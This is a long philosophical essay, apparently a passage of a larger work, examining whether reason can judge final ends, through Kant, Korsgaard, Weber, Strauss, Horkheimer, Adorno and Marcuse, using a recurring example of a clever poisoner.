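Suppose a man embezzles from his firm for thirty years without anyone noticing. He invests the money carefully, looks after his health, keeps his friends and enjoys a long retirement. He could be a model of prudence in Kant's sense. Aristotle would say that he lacks practical wisdom, because he is wrong about what is best, and that he has not lived well, however much he enjoyed himself.

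Kant's prudence involves more than finding means. In the *First Introduction* he says that a prudent person also has to determine what happiness consists in, whereas the end of a rule of skill is already known. This resembles the view that Aristotle's practically wise person works out what living well is. But for Kant, a person's happiness includes whatever that person counts towards it, so the embezzler makes no mistake about his happiness if he counts stolen money.

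Apart from skill in general, Kant's nearest equivalent to Aristotle's cleverness is what he calls worldly prudence, the ability to influence other people and use them for one's own purposes. For Kant, someone who has this ability but cannot combine his purposes to his lasting advantage is "clever and sly, but on the whole imprudent". Aristotle would not accept that the merely clever man's fault is a poor grasp of his own advantage, if "advantage" means only getting what he wants.

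No single excellence in Kant's ethics corresponds to practical wisdom. Kant thinks a good person needs both a good will, which acts on the moral law because it is the law, and judgement, sharpened by experience, to recognise where the law applies. Unlike Aristotle's practical wisdom, judgement is a talent that Kant thinks a bad person can have.

### Scoundrels and devils

Kant begins the first section of the *Groundwork* by claiming that nothing is good without limitation except a good will. Understanding, wit and judgement are good in many ways, but they can become extremely evil if the will that uses them is bad. He then says the same of self-control and calm reflection, which ancient philosophers had praised unconditionally. A villain's cold-bloodedness makes him "far more dangerous" and more abominable in our eyes (4:394).

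The second half of that remark is a moral judgement, but the first is about what the villain can do. Kant assumes that wickedness need not make a person rash or confused. He gives no evidence for this beyond the example, and he does not consider whether years of wickedness might damage a villain's judgement.

Kant extends the point to a whole society in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). The problem of setting up a state can be solved, he writes, "even for a race of devils, granted that they have intelligence" (8:366). Each devil needs general laws for his own preservation but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. The solution is to arrange the constitution so that their selfish forces check one another. For example, a devil who would like to rob his neighbour pays for a police force to protect himself from robbery, and the police stop him too. The devils then all behave as good citizens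 without becoming morally good.

Kant's devils have to understand incentives, foresee one another's tricks and design institutions that last, which takes intelligence in the ordinary sense. They also have to care about their own survival. A devil who would gladly die to see his neighbour dead would be as clever as the others but harder to govern. So Kant's solution depends on what the devils want as well as on their intelligence, but it does not require any of them to want what is right.

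### Whoever wills the end

Kant thinks it is easy to explain how a rule of skill can bind anyone. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means that are in his power, insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Kant calls this proposition analytic, meaning it is true because of the concepts in it. Willing something, unlike merely wishing for it, includes thinking of oneself as bringing it about. It takes geometry to discover that a line can be bisected by drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. But if someone knows that this is the only way and fully wills to bisect the line, then he also wills to draw the arcs.

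Without the qualification about reason, Kant would seem to be saying that nobody ever fails to will the means, and then it would be odd to tell people that they ought to. Some interpreters therefore read the sentence as a norm that a fully rational person would follow and the rest of us sometimes break. Others think that anyone who wills an end does will the means, if he knows what they are.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard bases an argument against the view that reason is purely instrumental on this difficulty. She asks why anyone ought to take the means to their ends, which most philosophers had thought too obvious to need an explanation. Her argument depends on a distinction between being mistaken and being irrational, which she explains in a later lecture, *The Myth of Egoism* (1999). A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar,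 thinking it is vodka, is mistaken but not irrational, because her action makes sense given what she believes. To be irrational, she would have to violate a principle of reason by her own lights.

The argument can be set out with another of the lecture's examples, a person who ought to see a dentist:

1. The instrumental principle says that people ought to take the means to their ends.
2. If nobody could break this principle by their own lights, it would only describe how people behave, and "ought" would be the wrong word.
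3. Suppose that a person's end is simply whatever she wants most. A woman knows that only a dentist can save her tooth, and stays at home because she is afraid. Then she wanted to avoid the dentist more than she wanted to save the tooth, so saving it was not her end and she has broken no principle. One could excuse everyone else in the same way.
4. So if people can break the principle, having an end must be different from wanting something most. The woman must have committed herself to saving the tooth, so that it remains her end even while fear keeps her at home.
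5. To commit herself in this way, she must regard saving the tooth as something she has reason to do, even when she does not feel like doing it.
6. So the instrumental principle applies only to someone who also accepts reasons for having ends.

According to *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, it is incoherent to hold the familiar view that the instrumental principle, which requires us to take the means to our ends, is the only requirement of practical reason. This objection has less force against Hume, who does not seem to think that reason requires even that.

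The argument does much less to show that anything is wrong with the poisoner. She may be convinced that she has excellent reason to kill her enemy, and the fifth step requires nothing more. Korsgaard wants the stronger conclusion that there must be ends which reason actually requires. She grounds both instrumental and moral requirements in autonomy, the capacity to give laws to oneself. But it would take another argument to show that the poisoner could not make her enemy's death her law.

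### Coherence without endorsement

Some critics think even the fifth step is too strong. Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain in *Structural Rationality* that many standard cases of irrationality involve states of mind that don't fit together. Someone may believe that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing whether he can cook.

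The same could be true of the woman with the bad tooth. She intends to save it, believes that she must see a dentist to do so, and does not intend to see one. She could restore coherence by making an appointment or by accepting the loss of the tooth. We can see that she should not stay as she is without deciding whether the tooth is worth saving. Kant's remark that we can escape a rule of skill by giving up the end fits this reading well.

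People also sometimes plan carefully for ends that they do not endorse. A weak-willed man who has resolved to leave another man's wife alone may still take great trouble to find out when her husband will be away. If he gets the day wrong, he has planned badly, even if he disapproves of the affair and regrets it afterwards. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is different from desiring, but doubts that choosing an end means endorsing it. He thinks one advantage of his own account is that it makes sense of what he calls "cleverness".

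Korsgaard can ask why anyone should care about being coherent. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that Joseph Raz called instrumental rationality a myth, and that his objections turned out to be instances of a wider doubt about whether coherence matters in itself. Michael Bratman answers that coherence is part of governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes John Brunero's difficult case for this view. Suppose the poisoner cannot give up her plan but does not know this, and decides after careful thought to buy the poison. She seems to be governing herself, so Bratman would say she has a reason to be coherent. She can be coherent only by buying the poison, so it seems to follow that she has a reason to buy it, which is hard to believe.

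Critics of Korsgaard can avoid this result by treating coherence as a standard for assessing people's attitudes rather than a source of reasons. The woman with the bad tooth would still fall short of that standard. This seems enough to answer the fifth step, though it leaves the instrumental "ought" much weaker than most philosophers had supposed. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* also defends instrumental norms that do not depend on moral ones, and attributes this view to Kant.

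Finlay goes further in *Against All Reason?* and doubts that there is any instrumental norm. Finlay argues that people would have to be able to violate such a norm, that it would also have to be reasonable to expect them to follow it, and that no version meets both conditions. For instance, if having an end includes being moved to take the means, nobody can violate the norm. If having an end is only having a wish, people can easily violate the norm, but it is not reasonable to expect them to pursue everything they wish for.

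If Finlay is right, a planner can be effective without recognising any norm. The poisoner's program in the last section could pick the deadliest drug without any notion that it ought to. Korsgaard could reply that such a program does not really act or have ends. Even if she is right, the drug it picked would still kill the patient. Her argument is about what someone must accept to be bound by a norm, and it does not limit how well something could plan without being bound by one.

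### What is wrong with the poisoner

Kant supports the rationality claim. He identifies the will with practical reason, the capacity to act on principles. If reason determined the will completely, people would choose only what reason recognised as good, so the will of a person who chooses evil does not fully accord with reason. But Kant does not think that good ends are part of what it means to have understanding, and wickedness does not make his cool scoundrel any worse at planning.

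Kant has an answer to the poisoner who has decided, on reflection, that the death is worth bringing about. He says that people must act only on principles that they could also will as universal laws. He considers a man who needs money and intends to promise to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get a loan by making one. So he cannot consistently will his principle as a universal law. He wants other people to keep the rule while he makes an exception for himself. Kant allows that the lie might serve the man's welfare for the rest of his life, in which case it would not be imprudent.

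The test applies less clearly to murder from hatred. The poisoner's principle might be to poison anyone she hates if nobody will catch her. If everyone adopted it, she would be in danger from her own enemies, and most people could not will that. But she might think the murder worth the danger. Allen Wood, who translated the *Groundwork*, points out in his notes that Kant later based most duties on a different formula, which requires us to treat humanity as an end in itself. Her murder plainly violates that formula. But the formula presupposes that her enemy has a worth she must respect, and she would want to know why she should accept this.

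Kant argues indirectly that reason must be for something more than satisfying desires. He says that if nature had wanted human beings only to be happy, instinct would have achieved this better than reason, and that the people who use reason most to pursue enjoyment are often the least contented. The argument depends on his assumption that nature gives a living thing only the best instrument for each purpose. A reader who thinks reason evolved because it was useful enough will not accept this assumption.

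Kant says that no example can prove that there is a categorical imperative, because a person who seems to act from duty may secretly be afraid of disgrace. He leaves the proof to the last section of the *Groundwork*, where he tries to derive morality from freedom. Korsgaard, writing in 2024, thinks that he came closer to the truth in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he derives freedom from morality, and that elements of both arguments are needed. Horkheimer and Adorno were more pessimistic and read the Marquis de Sade's villains as followers of Kantian reason. If the proof fails, Kant has not shown that the poisoner is unreasonable, though he can still call her evil.

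## Weber on rational action and conflicting values

Like Kant, Max Weber admired people who act on principle, but he did not think reason could prove which principles were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* describes him as seeking a freedom that is not arbitrary but does not rely on a universal law of reason. His account of rational action in *Economy and Society* includes people who devote their lives to a value, but it does not establish whether the value deserves their devotion.

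### Four types of action

Weber classifies actions by what guides the person who performs them. Jürgen Habermas later revised the list, which in Weber's version has four types:

- Instrumentally rational action (*zweckrational*) comes from weighing ends, means and side effects against one another.
- Value-rational action (*wertrational*) comes from a conscious belief that some way of acting is valuable in itself, whatever its prospects of success.
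- Affectual action comes from emotion, such as rage or devotion.
- Traditional action comes from long habit.

Suppose a captain stays on a sinking ship. He might calculate that the passengers will panic if he leaves, and that a court would send him to prison. He might believe that honour requires a captain to stay until everyone else is off. He might be unable to bear losing a ship he has loved for twenty years. Or leaving might never occur to him, because captains stay and he has stayed in every drill. An onlooker would see the same thing in each case. But if three people were trapped below deck and nobody could reach them, the calculating captain would take the last lifeboat, because he could do no more good and no court would blame him, while the captain who acts from honour would stay. Weber adds that most real actions mix these types.

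Weber defines instrumentally rational action to include comparing ends as well as choosing means. He says people can choose between conflicting ends in two ways. They may decide on the basis of their values, in which case only their choice of means is instrumentally rational. Or they may treat their ends as given wants, rank them by urgency and satisfy as many as they can, much like the planner in decision theory. He thinks that purely instrumental action, unrelated to fundamental values, is only a limiting case.

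Value-rational people plan their conduct consistently around a value, such as duty, beauty, loyalty or a cause of any kind. An inquisitor who ruins his health hunting heretics because his faith demands it is value-rational, and so is a nurse who stays with plague patients because she thinks it her duty. The term describes how people hold a value and does not imply that the value is right. Weber says that absolute devotion always looks irrational from the instrumental point of view, since devoted people pay less attention to consequences. But as Kalberg (1980) emphasises in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, Weber thought that nothing is irrational in itself, only from a particular standpoint. A pleasure-seeker finds a monk's life irrational, though the monk may organise it consistently around his own values.

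In a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), edited by Stephen Turner, the social theorist Jon Elster suggests expressing value-rationality as an absolute order of priority. Suppose a captain gives 50 points to doing his duty and 100 to surviving. If he has a 10 per cent chance of surviving on board and 95 per cent in the lifeboat, staying is worth 50 + 10 = 60 and leaving is worth 95, so he leaves. If his chance on board were 60 per cent, staying would be worth 110, and he would stay. A captain who gives duty absolute priority stays either way. He considers his chances only when he has to choose between two ways of doing his duty.

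Weber gives the impulse to revenge as an example of affectual action, and the poisoner's hatred seems to be of this kind. Elster points out that someone can pursue an end supplied by emotion with great skill. The poisoner does this instead of lashing out, so her end is affectual and her choice of means is instrumentally rational. If she lived in a feuding society and killed because family honour required it, her action would be value-rational too.

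### Rational institutions

Weber also distinguishes formal from substantive rationality. Elster warns against equating the first with instrumental rationality and the second with devotion to values, because Weber uses "formal" and "substantive" mainly for institutions, while the types of action describe individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does equate them in this way.

An institution is formally rational if people can calculate what it will do, usually because its officials apply general rules to everyone. It is substantively rational if it systematically pursues some public purpose, such as a particular distribution of goods. Suppose one housing office gives out flats strictly in order of application, and another gives them to the families in greatest need. Applicants to the first office can work out when their turn will come, but that office may leave a sick child in a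 damp room for two years without any official making a mistake. A clerk in either office might follow its policy out of duty, which is value-rational, or in the hope of promotion, which is instrumentally rational.

Weber finds a similar tension in markets. He calls money the most formally rational means of directing economic activity, because it lets a firm compare all its costs and returns in one unit. But a firm can produce at a profit only for people who have enough to spend, so even when its accounts are correct, some people may go without because richer buyers want the same goods.

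Kalberg uses "substantive rationality" more broadly. He applies it to friendship, socialism and Buddhism, since each orders conduct by a group of values, and he traces it to the human capacity for value-rational action. Elster thinks that a substantively rational institution is closer to an instrumentally rational person, because its officials adapt what they do to the consequences. The second housing office fits both descriptions, since it takes its purpose from a value and then looks for effective means. On neither account does the term endorse the purpose. An office that systematically reserved its flats for one race would also be substantively rational. (Kalberg accordingly rejects Herbert Marcuse's charge that Weber identified the formal rationality of capitalism with reason itself.)

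### Elster's criticisms

Elster's main criticism is that Weber neglects the rationality of beliefs. An action may make sense given what someone believes and still be irrational because the belief is irrational. Weber treated certain Protestants as models of rational conduct. They believed that God had already decided whom to save, so they could not earn salvation, but they worked hard to assure themselves that they were among the chosen. Elster objects that they confused causing something with producing a sign of it, like a feverish man who cools his thermometer to convince himself that he is well.

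Elster also thinks that Weber overestimated how often there is only one rational choice. To explain the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, Weber proposed working out what the opposing commanders, Moltke and Benedek, would have done with full knowledge, and then explaining how they departed from it. But the rational choice for Moltke depended on what he expected Benedek to do, which depended on what Benedek expected of Moltke, and this reasoning may have no unique result. There may also be no single rational choice when nobody can estimate the probabilities, as when a city council decides how much to spend on earthquake protection. People may also do the rational thing for bad reasons. If two biases cancel out, a historian who looks only for departures from rational action will miss both.

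A further criticism is that Weber tends to contrast selfish instrumental action with unselfish value-rational action. Elster points out that Weber overlooks people such as a donor who works out which charity would do the most good with her money.

These criticisms are mostly convincing, but they concern beliefs and the choice of means, and do not give reason any more authority over final ends. The poisoner's beliefs about drugs are well founded, and if no one way to kill her enemy is uniquely rational, she can pick any of the good ones.

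### The warring gods

Weber (1919), in *Science as a Vocation*, asks what science can offer someone who wants to know how to live. Earlier generations had hoped that it would lead them to God, true nature or happiness, and he thinks that nobody serious still believes this. Modern people do believe that they could in principle master everything by calculation, even if, like most passengers on a streetcar, they have no idea what makes it move. Weber calls this change the disenchantment of the world. It has weakened the religious answers that people once shared, and he does not think that science can replace them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

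1. Every science presupposes that its results are worth having, and no science can prove this. Doctors work to preserve life and reduce suffering, but medicine cannot establish whether or when a life is worth living.
2. Ultimate values are distinct and conflict with one another. Something may be beautiful in the very respect in which it is not good, or true without being beautiful, holy or good.
3. No scientific method can rank these values. Weber says he does not know how anyone could decide scientifically between the value of French and of German culture.
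4. So where ultimate values conflict, the individual has to choose.

Weber compares the conflict between values to ancient polytheism, in which people sacrificed to gods who were often at war with each other. His best-known example is the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus tells his followers not to resist evil and to turn the other cheek. Weber says that from a worldly point of view this is undignified, and that a person who does not resist evil shares responsibility for its victory. He thinks nobody could refute either ethic scientifically, and that each person has to decide "which is God for him and which is the devil".

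Weber still thinks argument about values can be useful. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support sending troops to stop a massacre in a neighbouring country. A scholar could tell her that nothing short of force is likely to work, that the soldiers will probably kill some civilians, and that the intervention may revive an old border dispute. He could also show her what each decision implies. If she refuses because killing is always wrong, she must also refuse to kill in defence of her own family. If she agrees because the intervention will save lives on balance, she can't reject other killings merely because they are killings. Weber thinks a teacher should stop there. He can make her see that she must either accept the means or give up the end, but he cannot tell her which to do.

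### From science to reason

Weber is persuasive about physics, medicine and history, but whether his argument covers all reasoning is less clear. He does consider philosophy, since the German word *Wissenschaft* includes scholarship of every kind, and he gives philosophers the task of working out which ultimate position a practical stand implies. But he does not prove that they can do no more than this.

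Weber's examples show that values differ, but not that reason can never decide between them. A photograph of a burning village may be beautiful partly because of the fire. If the photographer started the fire to get the picture, we can admit that the photograph is beautiful and still have excellent reason to say that he should not have started the fire.

Weber could reply that this verdict depends on a prior decision to put lives before art, and that we could not prove to someone who put art first that he was wrong. But requiring such a proof sets a very high standard. Weber also says that all science presupposes the rules of logic, and he finds this fairly unproblematic. If people can reasonably accept logic without proving it from something else, then the lack of such a proof does not by itself put ultimate values beyond reason. It is true that nobody can argue without logic, while a man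 who cares more about photographs than villagers can still argue. That makes him hard to convince, but the reasons he rejects may still be good ones.

The conflict over the Sermon on the Mount is also partly a disagreement about facts. A Christian may turn the other cheek partly because he believes that God will see justice done, and a politician may resist evil because he believes that nobody else will. If the Christian lost his faith, he might change his mind about resistance. Agreement about God would not remove every conflict, since some pacifists are atheists. But we would have to settle such factual disagreements before we could tell how much of the conflict concerned ultimate values.

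Weber has therefore given good reasons to think that empirical science cannot determine which final ends people should pursue, but he has not given good reasons to think that reason is unable to do so. His opponents still have to explain how reason could do this, and neither Kant's nor Parfit's attempt has persuaded everyone.

### Strauss's charge of nihilism

The political philosopher Leo Strauss argued in *Natural Right and History* (1953) that Weber's view leads to nihilism, because it implies that reason gives no grounds for judging any preference, however evil or insane, less legitimate than another. At the end of *Science as a Vocation*, Weber encourages each of us to find and obey the demon that directs our life. Strauss complained that someone with an evil demon could follow this advice too. He also thought that social scientists could not describe their subject properly without making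 value judgements. A scholar who described events in a concentration camp in detail but refused to speak of cruelty would leave out something his readers could plainly see.

One can answer Strauss that Weber does make demands of people. He wants them to face facts that are inconvenient for their own party, to be consistent and to be clear about the ultimate meaning of what they do. He says that a teacher who helps students gain this clarity serves "moral" forces. So he can criticise a politician who claims rights that his own principles deny him, or a revolutionary who will not admit that his plans are likely to cause deaths.

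This reply does not help with the poisoner, who knows exactly what she values and accepts everything it requires. It also assumes that clarity and consistency are worth having. Weber admits that even the value of science is a presupposition that nobody can prove in a lecture room, and the same seems true of the value of clarity.

A better reply is that Strauss's conclusion does not follow. If reason cannot judge ultimate values, it cannot judge them equally legitimate either, just as someone without scales cannot conclude that everything weighs the same. Like Hume, Weber can condemn the poisoner but cannot tell her that she has reasoned badly about her end. Strauss might think that this is enough to count against Weber's view. An unwelcome consequence is evidence against a view only if we are more confident that the consequence is false than that the view is true. Many people are probably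 more confident that hatred like hers is unreasonable than they are of anything Weber says about science.

### The ethic of responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, another lecture published in 1919, Weber contrasts two ways of acting ethically. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction (in the older translation, the "ethic of ultimate ends") does what is right and leaves the results to God. Weber's example is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, who is unmoved by proof that his action will increase the oppression of his class, because he will blame the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those that arise from other people's ordinary failings. A captain who acts only from conviction stays on his ship because honour requires it, whereas a responsible captain would also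 ask whether his crew will row back for him and drown.

Weber criticizes the ethic of conviction more harshly than the ethic of responsibility. He suspects that nine out of ten people who profess an ethic of conviction are windbags. But he says that nobody can prescribe which ethic to follow, and that no ethics can settle when a good end justifies dangerous means. He is moved by the mature politician who feels responsible for the consequences and at some point says, like Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He thinks the two ethics complete each other in such a person.

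This figure resembles Aristotle's practically wise person. According to Weber, a politician needs passion for a cause, a feeling of responsibility and a sense of proportion, which is the ability to let realities work on him calmly. The politician acquires the necessary distance from people and things by habituation. Aristotle also thought that good judgement depends on trained feelings and attention to particular circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the ethic of responsibility reduces an ethical question to one of technically correct procedure, but this seems too narrow. A minister who has calculated that a policy will probably kill a thousand people still has to make a decision that further calculation cannot settle, which is whether he can answer for their deaths.

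Aristotle and Weber differ mainly about the end. Aristotle holds that a practically wise person must grasp the truth about what is best. Weber says that the politician's cause is a matter of faith and may be national, humanitarian, religious or of some other kind, though he excludes the pursuit of power for its own sake. He also thinks that vanity tempts politicians to lose their objectivity, which is a limited version of the dependence claim. But a nationalist who sincerely believed in expelling a minority might be free of vanity, foresee the suffering and take full responsibility for it. Weber might detest him, but the man could have all three qualities that Weber requires. Aristotle would deny that he was practically wise. Weber's responsible politician therefore needs more than cleverness, but he does not need to be right about what is worth pursuing.

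### If Weber is right

If reason cannot decide between ultimate values, greater intelligence would still help people foresee side effects, notice conflicts among their values and see what a stand commits them to. Some people would give up an end once they understood what it involved, so intelligence could influence final ends without settling them. But two people who knew all the relevant facts and were perfectly consistent might still hold different ultimate values, and further thought would not show either of them which values were right.

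The rationality claim would then fail as a criticism of the poisoner. She would be irrational only if she were confused, inconsistent or evasive, and she is none of these. The separate-virtue view would also face a problem if wisdom includes knowing which ends are best, since there would be no such knowledge for her to lack. One could still call a politician wise for how he serves his cause, but not for knowing which cause is right.

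## Horkheimer and Adorno on instrumental reason

Max Horkheimer saw Weber's view that reason cannot choose between ultimate values as part of what had gone wrong with modern thought. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he complains that Weber recognised no kind of rationality by which people could distinguish one end from another. He thinks Weber's pessimism helped lead philosophy and science to give up trying to say what human beings should aim at. The book grew out of public lectures. Schmidt (2007) writes in *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School* that it was meant to give English-speaking readers the philosophy behind *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer and Adorno wrote in German and which is much harder to read.

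### Subjective and objective reason

Horkheimer begins with an ordinary man who is embarrassed when asked what reason is. When pressed, the man says that reasonable things are useful things, and that any reasonable person can decide what is useful to him. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason. It includes classifying, inferring and calculating probabilities, and people use it to fit means to ends that they more or less take for granted. In his earlier essay *End of Reason*, Horkheimer remarks that reason in this sense is as indispensable in modern warfare as it has always been in business.

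Subjective reason can compare two aims only if both serve a third. A town council using only subjective reason could work out whether a bridge or a ferry would bring in more trade, but it could not judge whether trade was worth more than quiet streets unless it treated both as means to something else, such as the residents' health.

Objective reason is reason that can judge ends themselves. Horkheimer finds this conception in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They believed that there was a rational order in nature and society as well as in individual minds, and that a life was reasonable to the extent that it fitted this order. In the *Republic*, for example, Plato tries to prove that someone who lives by objective reason will be happy. These philosophers did not deny that people reason about means, but they considered this only a limited part of reason.

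Horkheimer adds that when people use subjective reason to consider ends, they consider only whether those ends help an individual or a community to survive. This does not follow from the rest of his description. If reason is neutral between ends, it does not favour survival either, and the poisoner could use it to plan a murder that would end in her own death. Horkheimer could reply that most people want to survive, so a neutral reason will usually serve that purpose.

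### How reason lost its authority over ends

Horkheimer does not believe in a past golden age. He says that reason "has never really directed social reality", but that people once thought it could at least judge how they lived.

In Horkheimer's account, thinkers undermined that authority by using reason against superstition. Early philosophers told people that their myths were human inventions, and they needed concepts they took to be true to do this. A Pythagorean theory of numbers that began in myths about the stars became Plato's theory of ideas, which exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. Much later, the philosophers of the Enlightenment attacked religion in the name of reason. In a passage quoted by Shea (2021), in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*, Horkheimer says that they eventually killed metaphysics, the attempt to know the ultimate nature of reality, rather than the church. They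 also killed the objective concept of reason, which had been the source of their own strength.

In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the first chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno say that the Enlightenment's ideas of human rights fared no better than the older ideas it had attacked. For example, if a critic rejected the divine right of kings because nobody has ever observed God choosing one, and appealed instead to the natural rights of man, another critic could object that nobody has observed those either. In *Reason Against Itself*, Horkheimer grants that scientists can still study what values do. A sociologist might explain how loyalty holds an army together, but she would not think it her job to say whether the army deserved that loyalty.

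This history may explain why people came to doubt that reason can judge ends, but it does not show that they were wrong. A follower of Hume could accept the whole history and say that philosophers had slowly discovered a limit that reason had always had.

### Ideals without support

Horkheimer thinks justice, equality, happiness and tolerance have lost their "intellectual roots". People still pursue these ideals, and constitutions still protect some of them. But anyone who thinks only science can establish anything will find the statement that justice is better than injustice as empty as the statement that an egg is better than milk.

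Horkheimer gives the example of democracy. Many people once accepted institutions based on human rights as a good way to control the government and keep the peace. If powerful economic groups later find that a dictatorship would suit them better, and have a real chance of setting one up, subjective reason provides no grounds for objecting except that the plan might endanger their own interests. The same is true of tolerance. A king who tolerates a religious minority only because its merchants pay high taxes has no reason to continue once the merchants are poor.

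Horkheimer also criticises Bertrand Russell, who held that ethical judgements are neither true nor false but insisted that he would see what is horrible as horrible. Horkheimer admires this "courage of inconsistency" but says that, to be consistent, Russell would have to call the evil he sees an illusion. This does not follow, because Russell, like Hume, could condemn a murder from feeling without thinking that he was under any illusion about the victim.

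Horkheimer makes two claims here. The first, that subjective reason cannot show that dictatorship is wrong in itself, follows from his definition. The second, that people who have no rational foundation for an ideal are more likely to abandon it, is a claim about history and psychology, and he offers little evidence for it. People have made great sacrifices to defend democracy without any theory of its foundations. Belief in an objective order has also not always made people just; Aristotle, for example, thought that some human beings were slaves by nature.

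### Why not go back to metaphysics?

Horkheimer rejects a return to an older philosophy, and his main example of a revival that cannot succeed is neo-Thomism. The neo-Thomists, a group of mostly Catholic philosophers, were trying to revive the system of Thomas Aquinas, who had combined Christian doctrine with Aristotle's philosophy in the thirteenth century.

Horkheimer complains that the neo-Thomists recommended belief in eternal values partly because modern society needed it. If people adopt a belief because it will hold society together, they are using it as a means and still reasoning subjectively. He also thinks that old doctrines do not keep their meaning when everything around them has changed. Aquinas reconciled his faith with the best science of his day, which is no longer ours. The more such "artificial renaissances" try to preserve the letter of a doctrine, he writes, the more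 they distort its original meaning.

The complaint about usefulness would not trouble a Thomist who believed the doctrine because he found its arguments convincing. But Horkheimer had more general reasons for rejecting metaphysics, which Shea traces to Horkheimer's essays of the 1930s. He argued there that metaphysics distracts people from suffering in this world, that social classes have often presented their own interests as eternal laws, and that only an infinite mind could know reality as a whole. In *Eclipse of Reason* he adds that systems such as Platonism glorify an inexorable order of the universe and are therefore a kind of mythology.

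Horkheimer proposes that people use reason to examine its own history and limits, rather than build a new philosophical system. He thinks that reason grew out of the human urge to dominate nature, and that people must understand this before they can use it better. He wants philosophers to show that supposedly eternal principles belong to particular times, and to compare what a society professes with how its members actually live.

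### Odysseus and the Sirens

Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this urge with a story from Homer. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The Sirens know everything that has happened on earth, including what he suffered at Troy, and he longs to hear them. He plugs his men's ears with wax and orders them to row as hard as they can. He has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen but cannot steer towards the song. When he signals to his men to release him, they tie him tighter.

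*The Concept of Enlightenment* presents the scene as an allegory of what people give up for mastery. To get past a dangerous force of nature, Odysseus must also master the part of nature in himself that wants to give in. He survives, but the song can no longer affect what he does, and he listens to it much as a later audience sits through a concert. His men, who cannot hear the song, know that it is dangerous but not that it is beautiful. The master gives up happiness to stay in command, and the workers under him must give it up too because he commands them.

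Odysseus wanted to hear the song and to get home, and he arranged to do both, so one could reply that he did well. Horkheimer and Adorno have a stronger case where the sacrifice destroys what it was for. Suppose a woman works every evening for twenty years so that she can retire early and paint. By the time she retires, she has trained herself so thoroughly to ignore everything except work that she no longer wants to paint. Shea quotes Horkheimer's remark that the theme of the time is self-preservation, "while there is no self to preserve."

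The woman's plan failed by her own standards, so one can criticise it without any theory of objective reason. But this criticism does not apply to clever people who succeed by their own standards. The poisoner, for example, sacrifices nothing she values by controlling herself, and she gets the death she wanted.

Horkheimer and Adorno also say that people who restrict their thinking to administration become stupid when they have to do anything except manipulate those beneath them. This is a narrow version of the dependence claim, because on their account the powerful remain good at manipulating people, which is most of the skill a poisoner needs.

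### Kant and Juliette

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* contains a long excursus on Kant and the Marquis de Sade's novel *Juliette*. Sade's heroine robs and murders her way to a fortune and regrets none of it. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that she is an enlightened person by Kant's own standards, roughly as follows:

1. Kant defines enlightenment as the use of one's own understanding without guidance from someone else. Juliette takes no guidance from priests or custom.
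2. On Kant's account of knowledge, reason contributes order and unity to what people think. Someone can give a criminal life as much order as a virtuous one.
3. Kant thinks that virtue requires apathy, by which he means freedom from the control of feelings. Juliette has trained herself in this too, and advises a friend to plan crimes calmly, well in advance.
4. Pity or remorse might stop her. But these are feelings, and she sees no reason to obey them.
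5. So reason of this formal kind provides no fundamental argument against murder.

The word "fundamental" is important because reason can give Juliette grounds not to kill when she is likely to be caught, but those grounds depend on what she wants. Horkheimer and Adorno credit Sade with stating openly what more respectable writers concealed, though they do not recommend Juliette's way of life.

Of the figures in this tradition, Sade's Juliette most resembles the poisoner. But she does not kill in a rage, so hatred cannot cloud her judgement, and Sade makes her coolness part of her skill. Because she is fictional, her success is not evidence about real murderers. It does help to show that the idea of an agent who reasons clearly and consistently about evil ends is coherent, as the orthogonality thesis requires. Horkheimer and Adorno take this possibility as an indictment of formal reason,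 whereas Bostrom uses it to warn about machines.

Kant would reject the fifth step, because he thought practical reason also commands us to treat other people as ends in themselves. Horkheimer and Adorno answer that he had no adequate argument for this command, and that a businessman who gave up a profit out of pure respect for the moral law would look superstitious by enlightened standards. Even if they are right, they have shown only that order, independence and self-control do not rule out murder, and practical reason may involve more than these.

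### Marcuse on technical reason

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, argued that instrumental reason already has a purpose, whereas the complaint so far has been that it will serve any purpose. In a 1964 lecture on Weber, he claimed that technical reason is political because the purpose of controlling nature and people is built into technical systems, not just added later by their owners.

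Weber had said that a firm can calculate most exactly when its workers own none of the equipment and must accept the owner's discipline. Marcuse concluded from this that the calculation Weber presented as neutral presupposed that some people would command others.

Marcuse's claim is plausible for many machines and organisations. Suppose engineers design an assembly line so that a manager in an office sets its speed and no worker can slow it down. If the workers took over the factory, they would still have a line built for someone to control them, and they might have to rebuild it. The engineers' arithmetic is harder to see as a form of domination, because they could have used it to design a line that the workers controlled, just as Kant's physician and poisoner can use the same facts about a drug. Marcuse gives a good reason to ask what purposes people have built into a system, but he does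 not show that the ability to reason about means favours one purpose over another.

### What would objective reason establish?

The most serious objection to Horkheimer and Adorno is that they never say what objective reason would establish about ends, or how. They reject the older systems that claimed to do this and offer no replacement. Horkheimer knew that something was missing. While revising his lectures, he wrote in a letter quoted by Schmidt that what matters is "a positive dialectical doctrine which has not yet been written".

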